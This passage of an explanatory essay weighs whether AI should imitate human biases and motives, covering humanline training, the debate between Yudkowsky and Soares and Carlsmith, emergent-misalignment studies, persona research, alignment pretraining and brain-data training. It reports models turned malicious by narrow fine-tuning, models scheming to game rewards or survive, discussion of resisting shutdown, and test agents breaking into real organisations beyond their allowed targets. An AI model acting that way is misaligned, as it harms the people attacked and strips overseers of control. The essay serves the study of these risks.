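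AI also has limits and may need its own shortcuts. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (2023) studies anchoring in formal learning methods. Anchoring makes a method fail in some cases where another method could find the truth, but it can help the method find the truth faster when resources are short. The shortcuts that suit a machine may differ from human ones. Correcting a single bias may also leave its cause in place. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a model in which stopping too early produces anchoring in one kind of task and persistent repetition of the last answer in another.

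Resource rationality is a reason to keep biases in a system's model of people and to explain them. If the adviser's model accounts for people anchoring more when they are rushed, it can predict which patients will have trouble moving away from the first number they heard.

### Who sets the standard

The doctor's estimate of 23.6 days is a mistake by the standard of probability theory, but it is the best the doctor could do by the standard of resource rationality. Lieder and his co-authors question the common assumption that being rational means following logic and probability theory. No real person could meet that standard, because exact reasoning about one everyday situation with hundreds of variables could take longer than a lifetime. A developer who wants to remove anchoring has to decide which of the two standards applies.

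Researchers who test people face the same choice. Lieder and Griffiths list several supposed biases that make sense given the environments people are used to, or given goals the experimenter did not expect. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task* notes that researchers still disagree about whether such behaviour should count as biased.

By the usual standard, two equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice, however they are framed. But a surgeon who says "10 per cent die" rather than "90 per cent survive" may be hinting that the operation is a bad idea, and a patient who becomes more cautious could be reading the surgeon correctly. An AI adviser corrected to ignore framing would miss such hints in a surgeon's notes, though it would also be harder to manipulate.

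Developers who leave a bias alone are also making a choice, because the system then applies whatever standard was most common in its training data. They can hand part of the decision to the patient by having the adviser present both descriptions and ask which considerations matter most. This works for a conversation about one operation, but it is less practical for the thousands of small judgements the adviser makes when reading the medical evidence.

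### A corrected person has never existed

Removing human biases from a system may also weaken an argument for its safety. Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation rests on what real people have done and would do. Nobody has observed a person without cognitive biases, so their argument doesn't apply to a system trained to act like such a person. Cohen and Hutter don't draw this conclusion themselves.

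How much protection is lost would depend on the correction. An adviser that ignores framing still resembles some careful doctors, but correcting many biases at once could make a system much less like any real person. If one person in five lacked any given bias, and the biases were independent, about one person in 10 million would lack ten of them. About one in 30 billion would lack 15, so there would probably be nobody alive to compare the system with. Real biases are unlikely to be independent, which would make such people less rare, but a system could still lack a combination of biases that no real person lacks.

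Some human failings may also limit the harm people do. One of Cohen and Hutter's replies to Yudkowsky was that an imitator need only plan as people do, fairly well and somewhat lazily. If a developer treated that laziness as a bias and removed it, the system would plan more thoroughly and the reply would no longer apply. Other corrections, such as reducing overconfidence, could make a system safer. Either way, a corrected system needs evidence of safety other than its resemblance to people, as does any system that reinforcement learning has moved away from human behaviour.

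### A human distortion in the training method

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added a human bias, a distortion of probability, to the training of language models rather than removing one. They were trying to explain why online training on feedback usually gives better results than offline training, though it takes much longer. In offline training, the model learns from a fixed set of rated answers, often from other models. In online training, it keeps producing new answers, and another program scores them.

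Their explanation draws on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People tend to give too much weight to unlikely extremes and too little to likely, ordinary outcomes. In a standard formula, the weight of a probability a is

w(a) = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

There is no distortion when γ is 1, and for most people it lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.6, a 10 per cent chance of death has a weight of about 0.19, and a 90 per cent chance of survival has a weight of about 0.70.

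Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of a model's possible outputs in the same way. They argue that online training works better because its examples come closer to the probabilities people perceive. They also argue that clipping, which online methods commonly use to limit how much a single word can change the model, already imitates part of the distortion.

Their method, humanline, can be added to any training method that compares the model with a reference copy of itself. It makes two changes:

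1. **Syncing.** Every few steps, the reference copy takes on the state the model was in just before its latest update.
2. **Clipping.** For each word or word fragment, the program divides the model's probability by the reference copy's. In the main experiments, it limits this ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the penalty. A fragment whose ratio has reached 6 counts as 4.48 and stops pushing the model further.

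The main comparison used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three established training methods, DPO, KTO and GRPO. Each version was trained on about the same amount of data, and the same reward model rated the offline and online answers. GPT-4.1 then judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo. Because judges tend to favour long answers, Liu and colleagues reported win rates with and without an adjustment for length.

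| Training method | Win rate | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Adjusted | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| DPO | Unadjusted | 16.1% | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| KTO | Adjusted | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| KTO | Unadjusted | 14.1% | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| GRPO | Adjusted | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |
| GRPO | Unadjusted | 12.6% | 18.1% | 18.8% |

With the adjustment, humanline closed almost all of the gap between offline and online training. Without it, online DPO and KTO clearly outperformed their offline versions. Offline GRPO with humanline was more than six times as fast as online GRPO. On mathematics problems, humanline training of a smaller model collected new answers one sixty-fourth as often as online training, and both reached 59.3 per cent accuracy.

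Humanline's results depended on the data. With a 27-billion-parameter model, it reached an adjusted win rate of 67.5 per cent using offline answers from one model but only 56.3 per cent using answers from another, compared with 66.5 per cent for online training. Liu and colleagues present the match with online training as a pattern in their experiments, not a guarantee. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh noted that the Chinese coding model GLM-5 had already used a combination of online and humanline training.

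The experiments give better evidence that humanline works than that it works because it reflects human perception. Most of the improvement came from syncing, which changes what the model is compared with and does not distort probabilities, although clipping was needed to close the rest of the gap. The link between clipping and human perception is also weak. Liu and colleagues prove that clipping is a special case of their distortion, but only by letting the parameter corresponding to γ grow without limit, far outside the human range. They chose the clipping limits by trying out values, and several other settings did about as well. They report no comparison with a deliberately non-human distortion.

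Their starting assumption is uncertain too. *KTO* (2024), an earlier paper that Ethayarajh co-wrote, used prospect theory's account of gains and losses but left out its account of how people distort probabilities, because people never see the full range of a model's possible outputs. Liu and colleagues accept that prospect theory may not carry over from money to text.

Humanline also puts the distortion in the training method rather than in the trained model's judgement or its picture of people. Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the models' answers but did not test them for cognitive biases. A medical adviser trained with humanline might weigh a 10 per cent risk of death correctly, or it might exaggerate the risk as patients do.

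## Does training on human text produce human-like motives?

Human influence on a system's training does not determine how the system will judge a risk or what it will want. Cohen and Hutter's case for imitators avoids this problem because it rests only on behaviour. But developers now train language models well beyond imitation and let them act through other software, so it matters a great deal what the models learned from human text. If they acquired something like human motives, knowledge of people is a fair guide to what they will do in a new situation. If they learned only to portray people, predictions based on that knowledge could fail without warning.

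### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares answer no in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar individually, just as a language model has to predict a particular writer's next word and not an average writer's. She would become good at acting drunk without getting drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would even work against real drunkenness, because a drunk actress might confuse one drunk's next remark with another's. She would still be sober if someone then asked her to behave as she predicted one of them would.

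One objection is that people often predict another person's anger by becoming a little angry themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only because human brains share the same basic structure, so each can serve as a template for another, whereas a language model starts out unlike any of the people it has to predict. They also think good prediction rarely means acting out one course of events in detail, since a predictor has to keep several possibilities open. They don't rule out a machine with human states of mind, but they think nobody should expect current methods to produce one by default.

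The example of drunkenness favours Yudkowsky and Soares's argument because being drunk makes prediction worse, so training would remove it. A model that was kind whenever it played a kind character would not obviously predict anyone less well. The actress also had her own wishes before she entered the bar, while a network with random parameters has none. The analogy therefore explains how a predictor could avoid sharing its characters' motives, but not where any other motives would come from. To explain that, Yudkowsky and Soares need their separate argument that training leaves an advanced AI with a tangle of internal forces, and that its goals depend on how those forces balance.

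*If AIs are trained on human data* accepts that human data makes human concepts more likely to play a part in an AI's tangle of drives, but argues that this hardly helps. It gives the example of a million monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* with a few typing errors than the whole of Shakespeare, but will produce neither. A model that knows the word "kindness" might have some drive loosely connected with it, but few such drives would amount to caring about people in exactly the right way.

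*Can't we just train it to act like a human?* argues that bringing an AI up like a child wouldn't work, because children's responses to lessons about kindness depend on what human brains already contain. It cites ChatGPT's apparent enthusiasm for leading mentally unwell users deeper into psychosis as a sign that AI ends up with different values from humans. The example is ambiguous, since people also flatter those whose approval they want.

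### Strange motives and safe conduct

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) and in a talk that December. By then he had joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but he said he was speaking only for himself.

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have given early humans a direct wish to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model, by contrast, learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean before its developers start rewarding honesty and helpfulness. It could understand these concepts without caring about them, but Carlsmith thinks that learning them first makes them more likely to shape its motives.

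Carlsmith also complains that some people count only the bad cases. He argues that anyone who took the erratic behaviour of "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, as evidence that AI is hard to control should take the rarity of such episodes since then as evidence that it is easier to control. Still, he finds it quite plausible that current models have strange motives. In a transcript he showed in his talk, a model considering whether to cheat on a task kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions" in its private reasoning.

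Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about the consequences of strange drives. They expect catastrophe because a superintelligent AI would take over the world and reshape it to suit its drives. Carlsmith accepts that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it can would probably leave a world worth almost nothing to people. But he would not trust a human with that much power either, and he doesn't think anyone should be trying to build such a system. He wants AI that follows instructions and refuses to take certain actions, such as resisting shutdown.

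This kind of refusal may not need to be exactly right to work. An honest person won't tell a lie now even to avoid telling five later, and someone with a slightly different idea of honesty could be just as safe to deal with. Similarly, an image classifier may mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still be reliable enough for everyday use.

Carlsmith concedes that the refusals might not hold. An AI with long-term goals could search for a harmful plan that its rules do not quite forbid, and strange motives make it harder to predict which plans it would find. An AI that hid its aims would also make the tests meant to reveal them unreliable. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives in AI that is smarter than people. He is more hopeful about less capable systems, which he wants to use for research on making their successors safe.

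An AI that had faithfully absorbed human motives might resist shutdown and retraining, which are two of the main ways to correct it. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist death and brainwashing. A company can copy an AI, alter its character and switch it off, and a person in that position would have good reason to object.

### What each side should expect to see

A chatbot's everyday politeness is weak evidence for either view, since a model could be polite whether its motives were human-like or alien. The views differ more about what happens when training or circumstances change. If a model's motives come from characters in human text, then training it to do one bad thing should change the rest of its behaviour in ways that fit a recognisable kind of person. Changing how the text portrays AI should also change how the model behaves. If its motives are alien, its behaviour might follow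 these patterns for a while, but its real aims would show once it became capable enough or met a sufficiently unfamiliar situation.

Carlsmith argues that the second view should have led people to expect that by December 2025 models would reason that they were aliens, that they wanted a different world from people, and that they should therefore scheme to take over. Models already seemed to him nearly capable of this reasoning. He had seen models scheme in ways related to gaming their rewards or surviving, but not for this reason, and he added that the evidence might be different six months later. Yudkowsky and Soares place the decisive test after AI has become much smarter, so the absence of such reasoning in current models does little to refute their view. For the same reason, they cannot count much of what current models do as confirmation.

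### Bad code and bad characters

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) describe an example of the first pattern. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it a short extra round of training on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

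The educational version is an especially useful comparison because both versions contained insecure code and differed only in the apparent reason for writing it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains the result by treating each training example as evidence about the character whose answers the model is predicting.

Such evidence could add up quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives a 1 per cent probability to its character being malicious. A malicious character would write insecure code half the time, and a decent one would do so by accident 5 per cent of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so the probability is 9 per cent after one answer, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. If the user asks for insecure code to use in a class, both characters would supply it, so the probability stays at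 1 per cent. Marks and colleagues think that a strict version of this account, in which training only revises a model's predictions, goes beyond the evidence.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on the bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also made models malicious. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspected that the training was drawing on something the model already represented.

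To look for it, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training, using a tool that separates the activity into 2.1 million patterns. They strengthened the 1,000 most promising patterns one way to test them, and narrowed them down to ten. They called the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. About 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the effects of the insecure code.

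Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested four openly available models. They asked each model each of eight open-ended questions 30 times, and another model judged the answers. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. After training on good advice, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

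Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns responsible. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Further training on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Models may therefore learn about the villain's role from stories, but something about the question-and-answer form, or about machine-written prose, seems to matter in getting them to adopt it. The search was also indirect, because the models' developers had not disclosed their pretraining data and the researchers had to use a public collection.

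The amount of bad material in pretraining may affect how widely misalignment spreads only for some tasks. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports results from an artificial setting where researchers controlled all the training data. The amount of bad material had little effect on how widely misalignment spread from an easy task. With a hard task, more bad material made misalignment spread further, and the ratio of the spread to the change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

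These results favour Carlsmith's view that human concepts help organise what models do. Insecure code and bad car advice have little in common except the kind of person who might supply them on purpose. But that person resembles a villain in a story more than a real programmer, since few people who write bad code want to harm humanity. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also notes that the theory does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it can explain everything the model does. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of these results, since a model could play a villain, as an actress does, without having the villain's motives.

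### The assistant and what lies behind it

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, apply the same idea to ordinary chatbots. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When a user asked why people crave sugar, Claude referred to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie.

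In another test, the researchers wrote the start of Claude's private reasoning for it, up to a mention of its secret goal. Claude then gave the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that later training rewarded that goal, so they trace it to the AI characters in the pretraining text.

They are less sure whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. One extreme view is that the model is a "shoggoth", an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask, much as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. The opposite view is that the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

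An intermediate possibility is that a system deceives users by switching between characters who are each honest. If developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play a character who knows about them and lies. Or it might usually play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever those Olympics come up. Neither Alice nor Bob lies, so examining only the characters' motives would not reveal that the system is deceiving its users.

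Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text to continue, in which a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. In one version, heads led to a probability problem that Claude likes and tails to a harmful task that it dislikes. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, it tended to favour the side that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model it was made from typically produced each side about 50 per cent of the time.

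A pure predictor would have left the coin fair, especially since the words were the user's, not the Assistant's. So later training had produced a preference that affected more than the Assistant's lines. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, while on the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to other text. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a chatbot is still only a predictor, but it does not show which explanation is right.

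Marks and colleagues accept that enough later reinforcement learning could lead a language model to pursue goals without drawing on human characters, as programs such as AlphaGo Zero do. They had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training, but they describe this as an impression, not a measurement. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay pointed to another possibility from the forecast *AI 2027*, in which large amounts of reinforcement learning distort the model's existing character.

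### Changing how the text portrays AI

If a chatbot's character comes from the text it is trained on, then better stories about AI should produce a better chatbot. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

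The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The scenarios came in two sets, the first drawn from articles and similar sources and the second from textbooks. The machine-written documents covered the situations in the first set but not the second.

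| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions they did not cover. The evidence that bad portrayals do harm is weaker. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45 and 51 per cent suggest little disposition either way. The extra bad examples also made no difference on the textbook questions.

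All the models then had the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, which a simple theory of role models would not predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Adding good examples only in the last tenth or so of pretraining produced most of the benefit, but even when included throughout, they did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

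Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated roughly this kind of experiment. They wrote that a model trained only on humanity's kindest words might move its trainer to tears, but the kindness "wouldn't be real". Choices between two written options cannot refute them, because a model could pick the good option after learning what well-behaved AI characters do in such stories. The experiment does show that human- and machine-written text about AI can change a model's choices in situations it has not read about. If a model made good choices in every situation that mattered, even as a performance, people would get much of the safety they want from a good motive.

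### When agents left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers.

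Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

The agents had been both pretrained on human text and trained with reinforcement learning, and three explanations of their interest in the scoring program fit what METR found. Reinforcement learning easily explains it, since the score determines which behaviour training strengthens. The agents could also have picked it up from human text, since students try to find out how examiners mark and some hackers break into systems out of curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares could describe it as a strange drive that training created and nobody wanted.

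The incidents show that pretraining on human text, combined with the agents' other training, did not guarantee that they would attack only the systems they had permission to test, as a conscientious professional would. They do not show whether the human text failed to provide decent motives, or whether reinforcement learning weakened any it did provide. The tests required the agents to break into systems, so the error was in the choice of target. The faulty configuration of Anthropic's tests makes it even harder to infer its models' motives from their actions.

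The behaviour in METR's account is closer to what Carlsmith had already seen, which was models breaking rules in pursuit of a task or a reward. He thought an alien-motives view predicted that an AI would decide to take over because it wanted a different world, and METR's account does not describe that reasoning. This is only mildly reassuring, since an apparently narrow interest in a scoring program was enough to lead hundreds of agents to attack a real company.

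Good behaviour in conversation would not have ruled out such an attack. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which standard safety training made a model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned when carrying out tasks as an agent. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to break the model's association between gaming a reward and being bad. This suggests that reinforcement learning can encourage a behaviour while the training text determines what other behaviours come with it.

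To separate the two influences, researchers would need to give the same task to capable agents that differed only in their pretraining text or only in their reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues' models differ only in their pretraining text, but they are too weak to act as agents and did not go through the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

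## What brain recordings and psychology experiments add to text

Tice and colleagues changed which documents a model learned from, but their models still learned only from writing. Much of human judgement is never written down. A driver may brake before she can say what looked wrong, and a juror may feel a sentence is unfair without being able to explain why. Brain recordings and psychology experiments might capture some of what is missing. They cost far more to collect than text, so they are worth having only if they contain something a system could not learn from text.

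### Judgements that people cannot explain

*WBE and DRL*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern began in 2018, calls using such recordings "brain imitation learning" and credits the idea to an online commentator known as starspawn0. The essay treats a brain recording as a richer label. Someone labelling photographs for a training set gives each one a word or two, such as "cat". An eye tracker can record which parts of the photograph the same person looked at, and a brain scanner can take thousands of measurements of their response.

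Gaze is the simplest case. Drivers look at the parts of a scene that matter, so a network that learns to predict where they look doesn't have to discover on its own which parts are important. Drivers couldn't easily write this information down, because people generally can't explain how they direct their eyes. The essay suggests that brain activity would be especially useful for judgements that are hard to label, such as moral judgements and feelings of safety or fairness.

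One of its proposals uses brain activity to measure how similar two pictures seem to people. A simple version would train an image classifier to lower

penalty = labelling error + λ × (network distance − brain distance)²

Each distance measures how differently the network, or the brain, responds to the two pictures, and λ sets how much weight the comparison gets. Suppose pictures of a dog and a wolf produce similar brain activity, but the network responds to them as differently as it does to pictures of a dog and a bus. The second term would then be large even if the network labelled every picture correctly.

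Gwern was surprised that such methods worked at all and suspected that a simpler approach with a much larger amount of ordinary data would usually do better. Gwern still recommended brain imitation learning as a neglected long-term idea, reasoning that scanners were improving and consumer headsets would soon track eye movements.

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) extends the idea to the large models behind chatbots. Donoso, who works at the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, uses A for everything a person visibly does or says, B for the brain activity that produces it, and B* for the part of B that scanners can record. Since all of A comes from B, a perfect recording of B would contain everything the person ever wrote. Donoso hypothesizes that B* also contains things that never appear in A, such as how confident the person was in a choice, which alternatives they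 considered and how much effort it took.

The hypothesis doesn't follow from the claim that behaviour comes from the brain, though that claim is hard to dispute. B* is a blurred sample of B, and the blurring may hide the hesitations that don't show in behaviour. People can also report some of their hesitations when asked. Donoso adopts a sensible test from Mineault and colleagues (2025), who argue that brain data is useful when it is cheaper than behavioural data or when no behaviour would reveal the same information.

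Because scans are expensive, Donoso would use them only at particular points in training. One proposal, reinforcement learning from human brain, would record people's brain activity while they rate a model's answers. Training would then maximise

rating score + α × valuation signal − β × divergence from the base model

The rating score comes from a reward model, as in ordinary training on human feedback. The valuation signal comes from brain regions that respond to reward and value, and α sets its weight. Nobody can scan a person's brain response to every answer a model tries during training, so another model would probably have to predict the signal.

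Donoso considers it an advantage that some of these brain responses are automatic, because people don't have to express them deliberately. But an automatic response can be a poor guide to what someone wants on reflection. Suppose an honest but unwelcome answer has a rating score of 0.8 and a valuation signal of 0.2, while a flattering answer has 0.7 and 0.9. If both diverge equally from the base model, the honest answer scores higher overall when α is 0, but the flattering one scores higher once α is above about 0.14. A model that learned to trigger the brain's reward response would be the kind of system that Kumar and Garrabrant feared, optimised for how people judge and not for what they want.

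Donoso also suggests using brain activity to estimate how confident a rater is. Training could then give less weight to hesitant ratings without rewarding answers for being pleasant. But raters could also state their confidence, so a scan would help only if it was more accurate than their own reports.

Donoso's other main proposal, chain of thought from human brain, concerns reasoning. People would solve problems in a scanner while researchers tracked signals linked to their confidence in the current approach and in its alternatives. In one version, a model would learn to continue when confidence is high, switch to another line of reasoning when it is low, and work on a smaller part of the problem when it is in between. Donoso acknowledges that hard problems can take people hours or days, longer than anyone can stay in a scanner, and that lessons from short problems may not carry over to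 harder ones. The paper is theoretical and tests neither method.

### Decoding language from fMRI

The best-known evidence that brain scans contain usable information about thought comes from a language decoder that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published in 2023. It tests guesses with an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from what a person sees or hears. The decoder works in four steps.

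1. **Recording.** Three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner.
2. **Encoding model.** For each person, the researchers fitted a model that predicts the brain's response to any sequence of words.
3. **Candidates.** When the person hears a new story, a language model proposes words that could plausibly come next.
4. **Comparison.** The encoding model predicts the response that each candidate would produce. The program keeps the candidates whose predictions best match the measured response, extends them with further words, and repeats the comparison.

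fMRI is too slow for the researchers to read each word directly from the scan. The change in blood oxygen that follows a burst of brain activity takes around ten seconds to rise and fall, so at two or three words a second, each measurement mixes the effects of 20 or 30 words. Many sentences would fit each measurement about equally well, and the language model narrows them down to those a person might say.

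The decoder recovered some words exactly but more often only the gist. *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which partly funded the work, gives an example. One participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". It kept the topic but changed "I" to "she" and exaggerated how far the speaker was from having a license.

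The decoder's text matched the stories much better than chance by several measures, which is evidence that the decoder works. By most measures, this was also true when it used only one of three language-related brain regions. Fluent output is not evidence, because the language model would write fluent sentences without any brain data.

The decoder also worked to some extent without speech. When participants imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output. When participants watched silent films, the decoder produced rough descriptions of what happened. This suggests that it used information about meaning, not just the sound of words.

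The decoder's accuracy depended on cooperation. A decoder fitted to one person failed on another, and participants could stop their own decoder from working by naming animals or telling themselves a different story while they listened. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2023) noted that even 16 hours of recordings did not always produce accurate results, and thought people were very likely a long way from needing to worry about scanners detecting their thoughts.

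*AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) reports that the Austin researchers can now adapt a decoder to a new person with about one hour of training, down from 16 hours. Many people with aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke, could not follow 16 hours of stories. Earlier tests had shown that researchers could use the same stories or films to match a new person's brain responses to those of people already recorded, and then apply the decoders fitted to those people. The finding that a decoder works only for the person it was trained on is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2023, although the new person still has to spend about an hour in a scanner.

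Other recent decoders predict the language directly. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people. It trained neural networks to turn fMRI activity into the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, without testing one candidate after another. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* tried to decode single words, partly with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical activity and is much faster than fMRI. When its decoder was wrong, the word it chose was often close in meaning to the correct one. For "night", its five most likely words were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed".

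Electrodes implanted in the brain give a much clearer signal than scanners do. Two systems for people who had lost the ability to speak got about one word in four wrong when turning attempted speech into text. Researchers working on a later implant aimed for fewer than one error in 20 words, from a vocabulary of 125,000. These figures can't be compared directly with the scanner results, because an implant detects what a person is trying to say, while the Austin decoder has to infer what the person heard or imagined.

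Any of these systems could be enormously valuable to someone who can't speak. They offer much less to a developer training an AI, because they recover stories, words and intended sentences, which text already supplies in huge quantities. Donoso agrees that it would make little sense to scan people just to reconstruct what they would have written. Decoding shows that a scan contains some of the content of a person's thoughts, but the case for brain imitation learning also requires showing that training on scans makes a system better at a task or makes its judgments more like people's.

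### Training on moral judgements

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested this directly for moral judgement in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They used fMRI recordings from an earlier experiment in which people read short accounts of moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each from 1 to 4. They reduced each brain image to 1,024 numbers, one per brain region, and fine-tuned four language models to predict these numbers from the text of the account.

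The models also trained on ETHICS, a set of questions about whether actions are acceptable by common-sense morality. If brain activity carries information about moral judgement that the questions lack, models trained on both should do better than models trained on the questions alone. Their internal activity should also come to resemble the brain's.

Karpov and colleagues measured the resemblance with a brain score. They fitted a simple model to predict people's brain activity from a language model's internal activity, then calculated the correlation between its predictions and recordings they had set aside. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 no relation.

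| Model | Brain score before fine-tuning | Brain score after ETHICS and fMRI | Average accuracy after ETHICS only | Average accuracy after ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 | 64.1% | 52.9% |

None of the brain scores rose significantly. Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, and the differences were small compared with the variation between runs of the same model. For BERT-large, for example, the 95 per cent interval was about 44 to 79 per cent without the fMRI data and about 49 to 79 per cent with it. DeBERTa's large drop is based on only three runs without the brain data and nine with it. Across 450 fine-tuning runs, the team also tried several ways of choosing which moments of the recording to use, but none gave a consistent benefit.

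Karpov and colleagues used brain regions for vision as a control, because training on written moral stories should not make a model resemble them more. The models scored no better on the regions linked to moral reasoning and to understanding other people than on the visual ones. The researchers therefore concluded that the experiment had not produced the intended effect, and called for larger datasets and more effective fine-tuning.

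The result does not show that the idea fails in general. The largest model had 864 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and the recordings came from an experiment that was not designed for training AI. The 1,024 regional averages also leave out most of the detail in a raw scan, which can contain more than 200,000 measurements.

Even before fine-tuning, models that had learned only from text predicted brain activity to some extent, so text must contain some of the information in the scans. The relation was weak, since even a correlation of 0.271 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation. The unexplained part could include moral intuitions that text does not capture, but it also includes noise and the participants' other brain activity.

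Noise affects whether a scan is worth more than another opinion. Suppose a person's rating of an action measures its moral acceptability with an error variance of 1, and a signal from their brain measures the same thing with an error variance of 9. If the errors are independent, the best combination of the two has an error variance of

1 / (1/1 + 1/9) = 0.9

The scan reduces the variance by 10 per cent. Adding a second person's rating would reduce it by 50 per cent if the two ratings had independent errors with the same variance, and would cost far less. A scan would be the better choice if it measured something that no number of ratings could. Karpov and colleagues did not test whether it does, which would have required comparing training on the scans with training on the same participants' ratings.

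### Brain-tuning for sight and speech

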